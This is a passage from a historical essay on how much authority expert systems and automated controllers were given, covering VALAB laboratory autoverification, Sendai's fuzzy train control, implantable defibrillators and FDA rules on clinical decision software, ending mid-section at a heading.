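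VALAB went into operation in November 1988. It checked whether a patient's test results were within acceptable limits, whether they were consistent with each other, and how much they had changed since the patient's last test. It also took the ward into account. A very high level of one enzyme suggests an error in a healthy person but is plausible in someone who has had a heart attack, so VALAB checked for other signs of a heart attack, such as a bed in the cardiac unit. It could release an unusual result if it found a good explanation for it.

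Valdiguie, Rogari and colleagues (1996), in *The Performance of the Knowledge-Based System VALAB Revisited*, describe what happened next. If VALAB approved a report, it went straight out over the hospital network and printed on the ward. If not, the report stayed in a queue for the medical staff, along with VALAB's reason for stopping it. This is action with referral, and the division is the same as at Countrywide, where the mortgage program could approve a loan but left refusals to people. During a quiet fortnight in July 1995 the hospital's three laboratories had these totals:

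| Laboratory | Reports examined by VALAB | Released without review |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 3,198 | 1,625 (51%) |
| Blood cells | 3,664 | 2,788 (76%) |
| Blood clotting | 2,415 | 2,107 (87%) |

The chemistry figure is lower partly because VALAB received only the reports that the laboratory's ordinary computer had already blocked as abnormal. In two weeks, 6,520 reports left the laboratory without a specialist looking at them. This is hard to reconcile with Valdiguie and colleagues' description of VALAB as an aid to the decision maker that is not meant to replace anyone.

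Early results on whether the program stopped the right reports were mixed. *VALAB*, a 1992 paper, tested it on 200 abnormal chemistry reports. The program caught 75% of those with a real problem, and only one of seven experts did better. But it passed only 63% of the sound reports, and all seven experts passed more.

The 1996 evaluation of blood cell reports is more informative. Three pathologists and VALAB each judged the same 352 reports separately, and then the pathologists met and agreed that 49 should have been stopped. Working alone, the three had missed 30, 23 and 15 of these, and VALAB had missed 23. After the team adjusted VALAB to fit the agreed answers, it missed 8 and accepted 262 reports in all, so about 3% of the reports it accepted were wrong. This result overstates VALAB's accuracy, because the team tested the adjusted program on the same reports it had used for the adjustment.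 The perfect scores in chemistry and clotting have the same flaw. The pathologists' own misses are more striking, because they show that people were poor at this job, at least when they had hundreds of reports to get through at once.

VALAB tended to be cautious. Across five French laboratories, it stopped an average of 98% of the reports that needed stopping, compared with 83% for 19 human checkers, but it passed only 31% of the sound reports, compared with 93% for the checkers. In Brussels, *Evaluation of the VALAB expert system* found that it released 334 of 591 blood cell reports. Seven experts thought that only 82 needed a closer look, so VALAB must have held back at least 175 that were fine. A needless hold takes a few seconds of a specialist's time, while a bad release can send a doctor the wrong result, so a laboratory would sensibly accept many needless holds to avoid one bad release.

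By 1996 VALAB was in 35 European laboratories. Werfen, a diagnostics company, still sells it, now with 25,000 rules.

### Autoverification today

This practice, now called autoverification, has become routine in laboratories. Most current systems have far fewer rules than VALAB, but some of those rules still encode specialist knowledge. Çinpolat (2026), in *The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time*, lists the rules at a Turkish university hospital. One of them holds a report if potassium is extremely high while calcium is low. Some blood tubes contain EDTA, a chemical that adds potassium to the sample and binds its calcium. This pair of results suggests that EDTA got into the wrong tube and that the patient's potassium may be normal.

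The Turkish system automatically released 71% of individual test results, but it released every result from a tube in only 21% of cases. A laboratory could report either figure for the same system. The second is lower because every result from the tube has to pass. If each result has a 71% chance of passing and a tube has five tests, all five pass about 18% of the time.

*Designing and Evaluating an Autoverification RCV-Based System for Thyroid Function Profiles* (2026) gives both a release rate and a check for errors. At Peking Union Medical College Hospital in Beijing, the system checks five thyroid measurements. If the patient had the same test within the past 60 days, the system holds any result that has changed by more than chance would explain. The limit, as a percentage, is:

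√2 × 1.96 × √(A² + B²)

Here A is the instrument's variation and B is the natural variation within one person. The √2 accounts for variation in both the old and new results. The 1.96 sets the limit so that chance alone would exceed it about one time in twenty. For the main thyroid hormone test, A is 7.1% and B is 21.2%, which gives a limit of about 62%. A result can therefore rise by half in two months without this rule stopping it.

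In three months of normal operation in 2022, the system released 43,224 of 57,488 specimens (75.2%) without human review. After the laboratory loosened some limits that had proved too strict, the share rose to 77.8% and the median time to a result fell from 122 minutes to 89. About 70% of the holds after that change were for results outside a fixed range, and another 26% were for changes since the last test. The ten rules that check whether thyroid hormone results are consistent with each other, the closest to VALAB's reasoning, accounted for 0.4%.

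The evidence on errors is weaker. During a five-day trial, senior technologists reviewed 151 of the 4,540 results that the system had passed and found none that should have been stopped. This is somewhat reassuring, but if 2% of the passed results had been wrong, a sample of 151 would still have contained no errors about one time in twenty. At that rate, more than 800 of the 43,224 specimens released later would have had wrong results. Some co-authors of the paper worked for Siemens, which supplied the software and the instruments.

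Other laboratories have gone further. The trade magazine CAP Today reported that one in Perth, Australia, was releasing 70 to 95% of results in several areas with LabWizard, a commercial descendant of the ripple-down rules from Sydney. National bodies now advise on how to do this safely. Croatia's 2025 *National recommendations of the Working Group for Post-analytics* tell laboratories to check every rule before switching the system on, and to make sure no patient's results go out during the checks.

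### What the used systems had in common

NéoGanesh, a French program from the 1990s, had more direct control over a patient than VALAB did. According to *Artificial Intelligence Systems in Routine Clinical Use*, it ran at the bedside in an intensive care unit near Paris, where it adjusted and gradually reduced the help a ventilator gave to a patient's own breathing. One machine supplied its data and another carried out its decisions, so it was more like an implantable defibrillator than a consultant. The table lists it with the others.

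| System | Source of its facts | Output | Who had the last word | Degree of authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUFF | Lung instruments | A report | A physiologist, then the physician who signed | Draft for approval |
| Garvan-ES1 and PEIRS | Laboratory results | A comment on a report | The doctor who ordered the test | Advice |
| HELP | The whole patient record | A warning | A pharmacist or doctor | Advice |
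| ONCOCIN | A form the doctor already filled in | A treatment plan | The doctor | Draft for approval |
| QMR | A doctor's question | Facts about diseases, or a checklist | The doctor | Advice |
| VALAB and autoverification | Laboratory results | Release of a report | The program, or a specialist for the reports it held | Action with referral |
| NéoGanesh | Bedside instruments | Ventilator settings | The program while it was running | Action alone |

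Apart from QMR, these systems got their facts from a machine or from a form that somebody had to complete anyway. Their output either replaced something the hospital already produced or went to someone already handling the case. A doctor at LDS Hospital could benefit from HELP without deciding to use it. Each program except HELP and QMR covered one small area of medicine. HELP could range more widely because it didn't have to diagnose every patient and warned only when one of its rules matched.

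Doctors did use some systems that required typing. At the poison control centre in Rouen, in northern France, junior doctors answering the phone typed the details of each overdose into a program called SETH, which advised on treatment and monitoring. They entered 2,099 cases between April 1992 and October 1994, or more than two a day. They were already at a desk when they took the calls, and SETH covered 1,153 drugs. Few doctors can remember the dangers of that many.

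## Did the harm an error could do decide who got authority?

In business and industry, errors by the programs that acted without approval mostly cost money. A bad setting from LINKman wasted fuel or spoiled some cement. MYCIN, HELP and ONCOCIN dealt with patients, and their builders left the decision to a doctor. This pattern suggests that systems got authority first where their errors cost little or could be reversed, and that people stayed in charge where a mistake could injure or kill.

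"Cheap or reversible" conflates three properties of an error. The first is the size of the loss. MAX could waste a technician's trip, while CLUES could cost Countrywide tens of thousands of dollars. The second is whether anyone can undo the loss. JESQ could restore a printer limit it had raised, but an electric shock can't be undone. The third is whether a person has time to step in. An underwriter can set a mortgage application aside for a few hours, but someone whose heart has stopped pumping blood will die within minutes. These properties don't always go together. Countrywide's loans were large and hard to recall, but there was plenty of time to review them first, and the company still let CLUES approve them.

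### When a check pays for itself

A simple rule gives the conditions under which it is worth having a person check each case before the output takes effect:

p × d × L > c

Here p is the system's error rate, d is the chance that the checker catches an error, L is the loss the error would cause, and c is the cost of a check. The left side is the average loss that one check prevents.

In an invented example, a program gets 3% of its cases wrong, a checker catches half of those errors, and each check costs $20. If an error would cost $1,000, a check saves 0.03 × 0.5 × $1,000 = $15 on average, which is less than it costs. If an error would cost $100,000, a check saves $1,500 on average, which is far more than it costs. A check breaks even when an error would cost about $1,333.

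So far this supports the idea that the harm an error could do decided who got authority. But the loss is only one of four numbers, and changing another can have the same effect. In the table, d stays at 0.5.

| Error rate | Loss from an error | Cost of a check | Average saving per check | Does checking pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $1,000 | $20 | $15 | No |
| 3% | $100,000 | $20 | $1,500 | Yes |
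| 24% | $1,000 | $20 | $120 | Yes |
| 3% | $1,000 | $1 | $15 | Yes |

XCON's error rate was roughly 24% in 1980. At that rate, it made sense for an editor to check every layout, even if most mistakes were cheap to fix.

The $1 check is closer to the situation in a hospital. If a physician must see the patient anyway, reading a program's advice takes perhaps another minute, so c is small. A hospital could therefore keep a doctor in charge of a program even if its mistakes would do little harm.

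The rule doesn't allow for checkers who might "correct" a right answer, or for organisations that might pay extra to avoid a rare but ruinous loss. The cost of a check, c, must also include any harm done by waiting for it. In an emergency, waiting may cause the loss that the check was meant to prevent, which makes c as large as L. Checking then can't be worthwhile, however large the loss, because p and d are never more than 1.

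If the size of the possible harm had decided which programs got authority, those whose errors could kill would have stayed advisory throughout the 1980s. Three kinds of automatic control from that period are a good test of this.

### Driving a subway train in Sendai

The subway in Sendai, in northern Japan, opened on 15 July 1987 with trains that ran automatically between stations. Hitachi built the controller using rules taken from skilled drivers, so it counts as an expert system, though an unusual one that had no question prompts and gave no explanations. In *仙台市地下鉄の鉄道トータルシステム*, a 1988 paper from Hitachi and the city on the line's computer systems, 佐藤, 大島 and colleagues describe the controller's if-then rules as AI, or "knowledge engineering".

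Hitachi had already automated trains in Sapporo with a conventional controller, which followed a target speed for each stretch of track and corrected the train's speed whenever it strayed. Tuning never made it as good as an experienced driver. According to Hirota, in *Industrial Applications and Education on Fuzzy Systems in Japan*, the engineers eventually realised that drivers looked ahead and predicted what the train would do.

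Yasunobu, Miyamoto and Ihara (2002), in *A Fuzzy Control for Train Automatic Stop Control*, the English version of a 1983 paper, explain how they turned this into rules. Two of the rules for stopping at a station go roughly like this:

- IF the train is in the stopping zone, AND leaving the brake as it is will stop the train well, THEN leave it.
- IF the train is in the stopping zone, AND changing the brake by one step will be comfortable, AND the change will stop the train accurately, THEN change it by one step.

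The program re-evaluated the brake setting ten times a second. For each possible setting, it predicted where the train would stop and scored the rule's conditions from 0 to 1. The control is called "fuzzy" because conditions can be partly true. Each rule's score was that of its lowest-scoring condition, and the program applied the rule with the highest score.

The two rules score the stop differently. Suppose, for illustration, that the permitted error is 50 cm. For stopping "well", a predicted error of up to 50 cm scores 1, and a larger one scores 50 divided by the predicted error. The stricter score, for stopping "accurately", is 50 divided by the sum of 50 and the predicted error.

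If leaving the brake alone would stop the train 40 cm from the mark, the first rule scores 1. One more step of braking might bring the train within 10 cm, but that scores only 50 ÷ 60, or 0.83, so the program leaves the brake alone and avoids jolting the passengers. If leaving it alone would miss the mark by 2 metres, the first rule scores only 50 ÷ 200, or 0.25, and the program changes the brake unless it has just done so.

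In simulations with brakes up to 30% stronger or weaker than their nominal force, Yasunobu and colleagues stopped the train within about 10 cm of the mark, with half as many brake changes as under conventional control. *鉄道車両用制御エレクトロニクスの動向* (大村, 秋山 and 小野関, 1986) reports that Hitachi then simulated a whole subway line. The typical spread of stopping errors was 5 cm in one direction and 7 cm in the other, compared with 12 cm and 11 cm for the conventional controller.

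All this concerns how well the train stopped at a platform. A separate system, automatic train control, limited the train's speed to keep it from hitting another train. Mizuma, in *Measures for Ensuring the Safety and Security of Automated Operation*, explains that if the automatic driving fails, this system brakes the train to a stop. International standards typically allow automatic train control no more than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours and often allow the automatic driving one in a million hours, although Japanese operators tend to aim for the stricter figure in both.

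A mistake in the drivers' rules would probably have caused a rough ride or made a train overshoot the platform. A subway train can kill many people, but Hitachi had designed the system so that this part of the software was unlikely to do so by itself. In the checking rule, L is the harm an error can still do after every other safeguard has worked, which may be far less than the harm the machine could do.

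Such safeguards can fail. A driverless train in Yokohama set off in the wrong direction and hit the end of the track, injuring 17 of its 25 passengers. The Japan Transport Safety Board (2021) attributed the accident to the device that controlled the motors.

### Eight years of testing, and a driver on board

Nearly eight years passed between the start of Hitachi's project and the first passengers. According to Hirota, it took more than three years of work to reach a successful field test in Sapporo. The opening in Sendai came several years later, partly because government officials had to satisfy themselves that a new technique called "fuzzy" was safe. The Sendai City Transportation Bureau's *新たな交通インフラ整備* (2026), a history of the line, dates the first trial runs in the depot to March 1985 and the first over the whole line to January 1987.

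Togai (1990), whose company promoted fuzzy logic, adds in slides that permission came only after 3,000 runs with empty trains and 300,000 simulations. These totals may be unreliable, because the slides also give the wrong year for the opening and a 10% cut in power use, well above the 2 to 3% in Hitachi's own simulation.

Sendai also kept a driver on every train. The driver watched the track and would have led passengers out of the tunnel in an emergency. As the train left a station, a screen in the cab showed the platform so the driver could see whether anyone was too close. The US Office of Technology Assessment had already described this arrangement in other transit systems, where a single operator on board monitored the automatic equipment and acted as "the ultimate safety backup".

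Driverless lines opened in Kobe and Osaka in 1981, six years before the Sendai line. Their trains used older control methods rather than expert systems. Mizuma explains that they ran on elevated tracks, which were easier to monitor and evacuate than a tunnel. A crash would have been serious on either kind of line, so the harm a crash could do does not explain why only Sendai kept its drivers.

Hirota's other early example is a controller that Fuji Electric built for water purification. An operator needed more than five years to become expert at adding the right amount of chemicals, partly because the effect took a few hours to appear. Fuji Electric reproduced this skill with ten rules and tested them successfully in the city of Akita. The controller went into regular operation in another city a few years later. Hirota attributes the delay to "several political reasons" without explaining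 them. They may have included fear of what a mistake could do to a city's water, but if so, that fear only delayed the controller's use.

### A shock without a doctor

An implantable defibrillator detects a deadly heart rhythm and gives an electric shock to stop it. It is not an expert system. The first models applied two fixed tests to signals from the heart, with no knowledge base and no attempt to imitate a specialist's reasoning. They matter here because their makers gave them complete authority over whether to shock, when an error either way could kill the patient.

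*The initial case at The Cleveland Clinic Foundation of the automatic implantable cardioverter-defibrillator* (King-Rankine, Maloney and colleagues, 1985) describes how the device worked. It checked whether the heart was beating faster than a set rate and whether the heart's electrical signal had almost stopped returning to the baseline, as happens when the lower chambers quiver instead of pumping. If both were true, the device charged itself and gave a shock, usually 10 to 30 seconds after the rhythm began. If the first shock failed, it could give three more.

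A needless shock from a defibrillator was painful, and a badly timed one could make the rhythm worse. But about two thirds of people who die suddenly from heart trouble do so outside hospital, where waiting for a doctor's approval would usually have meant letting the patient die. Requiring approval would have done as much harm as the error it might have prevented, so the high stakes were a reason to give the device authority.

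The harm an error could do was also a reason to test the implantable defibrillator for a long time. The Heart Rhythm Society's *First Implantable Cardioverter-Defibrillator (ICD)* recounts that critics accused the inventor, Michel Mirowski, of trying to build "a bomb inside the body". Mirowski's team implanted a prototype in a dog in 1975, and surgeons at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore operated on the first human patient in February 1980, after more than a decade of preclinical testing. By May 1984 over 300 people had the device. Beudamed's *Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator (Non-Crt)*, a copy of the US regulator's record, shows that the regulator received the application in September 1983 and approved it on 4 October 1985.

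The early patients had little to lose. At first, they had to have survived at least two cardiac arrests, and doctors had to have recorded the dangerous rhythm despite drug treatment. The approval statement, which PubAnnotation reproduces, still limited the device to people at high risk of sudden cardiac death.

In a series of 65 patients, one-year survival among those who had the device implanted without other heart surgery was 75%, against an estimated 45% without it. The estimate doesn't come from a comparison group, but the Cleveland patient's history makes the benefit easy to believe. Doctors had to shock his heart more than twenty times in one day in April 1984. They implanted the device in May, and over the next six months it stopped nine attacks on its own.

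Doctors still had some control. They chose the patients, set the heart rate at which the device would respond, and could switch it off with a magnet. They also saw the Cleveland patient regularly afterwards. But no one could approve or refuse a particular shock.

### Controlling blood pressure from the bedside

Computers were also controlling patients' intravenous infusions before most expert systems existed. In *Automated treatment of critically ill patients following operation*, Sheppard, Kouchoukos and colleagues (1968) reported on 124 heart surgery patients monitored by an IBM computer, which controlled the infusion of blood according to "appropriate logic and rules".

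Later systems controlled sodium nitroprusside, a fast-acting drug that lowers blood pressure. Too little leaves the pressure dangerously high, and too much can starve the organs of blood. *Hypertensive crisis managed by computer-controlled infusion of sodium nitroprusside* (Hammond, Kirkendall and Calfee, 1979) describes 12 emergencies treated with such a system. Staff started the drip and set a target pressure. The computer then compared the patient's pressure with the target every two minutes and adjusted the drip.

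These were not expert systems in the usual sense either. They mostly adjusted a drug's dose to keep a measurement near a target, much as a thermostat controls temperature. Once running, they acted alone, but the drug wears off within minutes of stopping the drip, so staff who noticed an error quickly could often undo it.

Unlike the defibrillator, they did not spread widely. A 2017 paper, *Closed-loop regulation of arterial pressure after acute brain death*, calls automatic control of this kind "still rare in clinical medicine". A 2026 review, *Monitoring Inputs, Control Architectures, and Failure Modes in Closed-Loop Vasopressor Systems*, describes adjustment by hand as the current standard of care, though it deals mainly with drugs that raise blood pressure.

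The defibrillator's errors were at least as dangerous as those of the nitroprusside systems, so the danger of an error doesn't explain this. A more important difference is that a nurse in intensive care can adjust a drip without a computer, while a defibrillator patient may be alone at home. The 2026 review gives other reasons why the nitroprusside systems stayed in a few specialised units: poor sensors, slow computers and simple control methods.

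Leaving the job to staff has drawbacks too. According to the same review, staff typically take more than two minutes to respond when blood pressure falls, and infusions of one common drug leave patients outside their target range about half the time. Small trials suggest automatic control can do better. *Closed-Loop Pharmacologic Control of Blood Pressure* summarises a 2022 trial of 37 patients in which those on automatic control spent less time with low blood pressure after heart surgery than those whose drips staff adjusted by hand.

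### Low stakes were not enough

A program whose errors could kill could still be given authority if its builders tested it for years and limited the damage it could do, or if no person could act in time. VALAB and the autoverification programs that followed it also release patients' results without review, though a wrong result can lead to the wrong treatment.

Programs whose errors would do little harm did not always get authority either. A bad suggestion from Campbell Soup's cooker adviser would mostly have wasted a worker's time, but the program only ever gave advice.

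GENIUS's figures allow a rough estimate of the value of checking mortgage approvals, which General Electric did and Countrywide did not. Underwriters at General Electric rejected about 2% of the system's recommendations to approve, and each application put about $25,000 at risk. If every rejected borrower would have defaulted and cost the full $25,000, checking saved $500 per application. If only one in twenty would have defaulted, it saved $25, which may be close to what a short review cost. At that level, two sensible companies could easily decide differently about whether to check.

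The Credit Assistant at American Express is better evidence, because managers could give it more authority on busy days, when a wrong decision cost the company about as much as usual but each check cost more.

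## Did legal liability and regulation keep systems advisory?

The rule for when a check is worthwhile assumes that whoever runs the program also bears the loss from its errors. American Express did, because it lost its own money on a bad account. In a hospital, the patient suffers the harm, and a court may have to decide whether the doctor, the hospital or the program's maker is liable. A maker worried about liability had a reason to leave a doctor in charge, however good the program was.

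### Who pays for bad advice

An American patient harmed by treatment normally sues for negligence. The patient has to show that the doctor took less care than a reasonably competent doctor would have, and that this caused the injury. A doctor who was careful but wrong doesn't have to pay. Under strict product liability, a company that sells a defective product has to pay for the injuries the product causes even if nobody there was careless, so a bottler that inspects every bottle is still liable if one explodes and hurts someone.

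Strict liability applies to products but not to professional services, and an expert system had features of both. A company could sell identical copies of a program, but a program that recommended drugs was doing the job of a consultant, who isn't expected to be right every time. The difference mattered most for programs that were about as good as specialists. MYCIN matched Stanford faculty in its best-known test, yet the judges rated its prescriptions unacceptable 35% of the time. Under negligence law, its makers could have defended themselves by showing that they had built and tested it carefully. Under strict liability, they might have had to pay for a mistake that a good specialist would also have made.

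Courts had faced similar questions about printed information. In 1981 a federal appeals court treated an aeronautical chart as a defective product after an airliner crashed on its approach to Las Vegas. In 1991 the same court refused to treat a mushroom guide as a product, although two readers who relied on it had eaten poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. The judges remarked in passing that software that did not work as intended might be more like the chart. A common view by the late 1980s was that courts would usually apply negligence to medical programs, as they did to doctors, and reserve strict liability for special circumstances.

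Having a doctor between the program and the patient also affected liability. Suppose a program recommends gentamicin, the doctor prescribes it without checking the patient's kidneys, and the patient suffers kidney damage. Following the program's advice is a poor defence for the doctor, who is supposed to use independent judgment. The maker can argue that a qualified person had the chance to stop the mistake. Drug companies already had a similar defence, the "learned intermediary" rule, under which a company that properly warns the prescribing doctor has usually done its duty to the patient. If the program acts alone, its maker can no longer argue that a doctor could have stopped the mistake. *The wizard behind the curtain*, a later article on programmers' responsibilities, argues that the programmer then becomes the final arbiter of diagnosis and treatment.

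Having a doctor between the program and the patient could save the maker a lot of money even if the doctor never caught an error. In the earlier invented example, a program gets 3% of cases wrong and each error costs $100,000. If every error led to a successful claim and courts put 80% of the cost on the doctor, the maker would save 0.03 × 0.8 × $100,000 = $2,400 per case, without paying for the doctor's time. Liability could therefore keep a program advisory even where the doctor's review did nothing for the patient.

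Doctors had less reason to like this arrangement, but ignoring computers carried a legal risk too. Hafner, Filipowicz and Whitely (1989), in *Computers in medicine*, warned that as computers became common, doctors who failed to use them might be liable for departing from professional custom. They thought a doctor could be liable even for not using a technology that was not yet widespread, if the doctor had access to it and it reduced the risk to patients. A court had reasoned this way in 1932, when it held a tugboat company responsible for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast, though most tugs of the time had none either.

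### Arguing without a precedent

Randolph Miller, a physician who had worked on INTERNIST-1, wrote the best-known discussion of these questions in medicine with a philosopher and a lawyer. In *Ethical and Legal Issues Related to the Use of Computer Programs*, Miller, Schaffner and Meisel (1985) asked who should use medical programs and in what situations, and what legal status a program had if it gave medical advice.

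No court is known to have answered the last question in a case about a 1980s expert system, so writers had to reason by analogy with doctors, drugs and books. Decades later, Goodman and Miller's textbook chapter *Ethics in Biomedical and Health Informatics* still warned that "in the absence of precedent or legislation any legal analysis will remain vague."

The lack of cases is hard to interpret. No maker had a well-known court defeat to fear, but few doctors were using programs as consultants, so there were few chances to sue. A company can also find an unknown risk harder to insure against than a known one.

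### What doctors expected in 1980

Doctors had the most direct reason to worry about malpractice. Teach and Shortliffe (1981), in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, asked 146 doctors what they expected from programs that gave medical advice. Of the 146, 85 had registered for a Stanford course on medical computing. The other 61 came from a group of 149 Stanford faculty and local doctors who had not registered and were mailed the questionnaire.

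The doctors rated 17 possible effects. These are the three they considered likeliest, with two others for comparison:

| Possible effect of consultation programs | Average rating, from −2 (likely) to +2 (unlikely) |
|---|---|
| More government control of doctors' practices | −0.26 |
| Patients blaming the program for errors | −0.23 |
| Higher cost of care | −0.14 |
| Serious legal and ethical problems, such as malpractice | +0.32 |
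| Less efficient use of the doctor's time | +1.05 |

On average, the physicians thought serious legal trouble somewhat unlikely. Their answers varied enough that a fair number must have expected it, and the question combined legal problems with ethical ones. The 29 people on the course who weren't physicians, mostly researchers in medicine or computing, averaged −0.04 on the same item. The difference may be due to chance because this group was so small, but the results give no sign that doctors were more worried about the law than the people who might build the programs were.

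In a second set of questions, the doctors rated what a program should be able to do, on a scale where +2 meant most important. They rated explaining its advice highest, at +1.42, and never making a wrong diagnosis near the bottom, at −0.45. They could accept a program that was sometimes wrong, but wanted to see its reasons. Seeing the reasons would suit a doctor who had to answer for the decision, although the survey didn't cover why they wanted explanations. They gave the lowest rating, −0.80, to the idea that a program should become the standard for acceptable medical practice. A doctor who ignored such a program could have had trouble defending that choice in court.

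The doctors also preferred programs that helped with their work to programs that took over parts of it. Surgeons were the least enthusiastic, accepting an average of 4.35 of eight proposed uses of computers, compared with 6.03 among doctors in fields such as internal medicine and paediatrics.

Teach and Shortliffe saw no reason to expect a very different result nationwide. That seems optimistic, because all the doctors had some connection with Stanford or its course, and those in private practice, who were the majority nationally, expected more trouble than the academics did. Shortliffe had also built MYCIN around the idea that doctors would want explanations. Still, if fear of malpractice had been the main obstacle to programs like MYCIN, it should have shown up more clearly in their results.

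### An exemption for programs with a doctor attached

The doctors' biggest worry, government control, had some basis. A 1976 law required the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to regulate products intended to diagnose or treat disease, but it was not obvious how this applied to a computer program that only gave advice.

The FDA published a draft policy in 1987. Watson, Chapman and colleagues (2023), in *FDA regulations and prescription digital therapeutics*, list four kinds of software that it excused from registration and from notifying the agency before sale:

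- general-purpose products,
- programs that licensed practitioners made for use in their own practice,
- programs for teaching and non-clinical research,
- programs that "provide opportunity for competent human intervention".

*Genetic database software as medical devices* adds that the last exemption required the intervention to come "before any impact on human health occurs", for example where a clinician could use judgment and experience to check the output. Makers of programs that did not allow such intervention had to notify the FDA before selling them, and products that fitted none of the categories needed full approval. A 1989 draft repeated the policy, and the agency worked from it for almost 20 years.

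FDA regulation made programs that gave advice much cheaper for a company to sell than programs that acted on their own. A firm with a program that interpreted lung tests could start selling at once if a physician had to sign each report, as with PUFF. If the reports went straight to the ward, the firm would first have to deal with the FDA. The defibrillator's makers waited two years between application and approval, and a small software firm might not have survived that. Even a firm whose program rarely made mistakes could avoid this process by adding a line for a physician's signature.

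The exemption made some sense, because a competent doctor is a real safeguard and the agency could hardly have examined every program that printed a warning. But it required only that a doctor have an opportunity to intervene. A doctor who signed every report without reading it would seem to have met that requirement, and the maker didn't have to show how often doctors caught mistakes.

Washington Technology's *FDA Considers Software Regulation* (1996) reported that the agency was reconsidering the policy, and that software companies had no common response because they knew so little about what the agency was considering. One industry representative was alarmed that it might want to regulate health-related satellites and modems. A 1997 trade report, *FDA weighs policing electronic patient record*, described the agency as still deciding what to do about stand-alone programs. The agency already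 regulated software that worked with a medical device, such as a program that set the dose on a radiation therapy machine.

### Did the fear come first?

Worry about the law was older than any of these systems. The physician Carlos Vallbona was already reviewing the legal problems of medical computing in the mid-1960s, in *Social and Legal Problems of Automation in Medicine*. But the detailed arguments and the FDA's exemption came too late to explain the most famous decision not to use an expert system:

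| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1976 | The FDA gains its powers over medical devices |
| 1978 | Stanford stops work on MYCIN |
| 1979 | PUFF begins interpreting lung tests in San Francisco |
| 1981 | ONCOCIN goes into use at Stanford's cancer clinic |
| 1985 | Miller and colleagues publish their paper on legal issues |
| 1987 | The FDA publishes its draft policy |
| 1988 | VALAB begins checking laboratory results in Toulouse |

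MYCIN's builders gave practical reasons for shelving it, such as the time a consultation took, and the history of their other programs supports this account. PUFF and ONCOCIN came from the same university and went into use within about three years of the decision on MYCIN, when the law was just as unsettled. If liability had kept MYCIN off the wards, it should also have caused trouble for ONCOCIN, which recommended doses of highly toxic cancer drugs. MYCIN's builders could have worried about lawsuits before any article on the subject was published, but the legal explanation looks like one that people supplied later, when they had a literature to draw on.

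The law probably had more influence on who made the final decision. American states allow only licensed people to practise medicine, and a program can't hold a licence. Physicians were already signing lung reports and clinic notes before PUFF and ONCOCIN existed, and the builders designed their programs to fit that practice. Nobody had to fear a lawsuit for the programs to stay advisory. That required no legal work, while giving either program the final decision would have meant changing an arrangement that everyone already understood.

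However, a legally responsible person does not have to approve every case. A laboratory's management normally answers for its results whether a technician or a program releases them. VALAB could release thousands of reports without review because the hospital remained responsible for the laboratory's work as a whole. A doctor is responsible for a particular patient, which makes it harder to hand over any one decision to a program.

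### Wrong orders and bad loans

A customer who received the wrong parts from Digital could claim breach of contract. The remedy was usually to supply the right parts, and computer sellers commonly limited their liability for other losses by contract. American courts generally left such purely financial losses to contract law, including the Uniform Commercial Code, the standard rules for sales. Strict product liability applied mainly to injuries and damaged property. The legal appendix to the Institute of Medicine's *The Computer-Based Patient Record* (1997) shows that the same contract rules applied when a hospital bought a records system. However, a hospital's computer could also contribute to an injury.

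Digital had the same obligations to its customers whether XCON or a technical editor made a mistake, so letting the program do more hardly changed the company's legal position. Digital also owned the program, ran it and dealt with the customer, so there was no outside maker or independent professional with whom it could dispute blame. Such disputes were possible when a company sold a diagnostic program to hospitals, because the maker and the professionals using the program were separate parties.

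Lending was legally riskier, but only when the lender refused an applicant. A lender that approves a bad loan loses its own money, but the borrower is unlikely to sue over it. Refusing a good applicant may violate the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, which forbids discrimination on grounds such as race or sex. An applicant who sues and wins can collect actual losses and up to $10,000 in punitive damages. In a class action, the limit on punitive damages is $500,000 or 1% of the lender's net worth, whichever is less.

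This fits the way Countrywide used CLUES, which could approve loans but left refusals to underwriters. Countrywide also had commercial reasons for this, so its choice can't show how much the law mattered. Liability also doesn't explain why General Electric had people check the approvals that GENIUS recommended. Both companies were risking their own money, and applicants had no more reason to sue General Electric over an approval than to sue Countrywide.

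### The exemption after 2016

Congress wrote a version of the FDA's old exemption into law with the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016. The agency's current interpretation is FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January to replace a version only 23 days old. Software escapes regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions, which in plainer words are:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns from sensors such as heart monitors.
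2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's symptoms and test results or published guidelines.
3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional, not a patient.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The fourth condition is stricter than the 1987 wording because the professional must have enough information to judge the recommendation, as well as the chance to reject it. MYCIN's builders had tried to provide such information with their WHY and HOW commands. An earlier FDA draft went further and required that users be able to reach the same recommendation on their own. *Genetic database software as medical devices* points out that such safeguards offer less protection as programs become too complicated for anyone to second-guess.

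Under the FDA's 2022 guidance, a program that offered one specific solution counted as a device, while one that offered a list of options might not, according to Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, a law firm's commentary. A developer could therefore avoid regulation by making a program list options instead of recommending one. Under the guidance issued this year, the FDA does not intend to enforce its requirements against a program that gives one recommendation, provided that only one is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other conditions. Gonzalez and Newberger note that the agency can withdraw this leniency at any time, and they question whether it has put innovation ahead of patient safety.

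One of the FDA's examples of exempt software is very close to MYCIN. It recommends a specific antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. But the agency does not exempt software for critical, time-sensitive decisions, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the reasoning. MYCIN might therefore qualify for a slow infection but not for meningitis. The FDA lists drug-interaction warnings like HELP's as meeting the third condition. VALAB could not meet that condition when it released a report that no professional had reviewed.

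Australia, like the United States, gives software makers an incentive to keep their systems advisory. Its regulator exempts some programs from registration if, among other things, their makers don't intend them to replace a clinician's judgment. *Where Does Responsibility Lie?*, an analysis of Australian law, finds that the clinician's independent decision helps protect software makers from regulators' scrutiny.

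The FDA may be moving towards a more gradual approach, at least for programs that use generative AI. In August it published a discussion paper on such devices and asked for comments (FDA, 2026). Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes a proposed scale on which oversight would increase as a program moves from giving information to acting autonomously, and as the harm a wrong output could do increases. Developers would then gain less by keeping a program just on the advisory side of a regulatory cutoff.

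### A maker that accepted the liability

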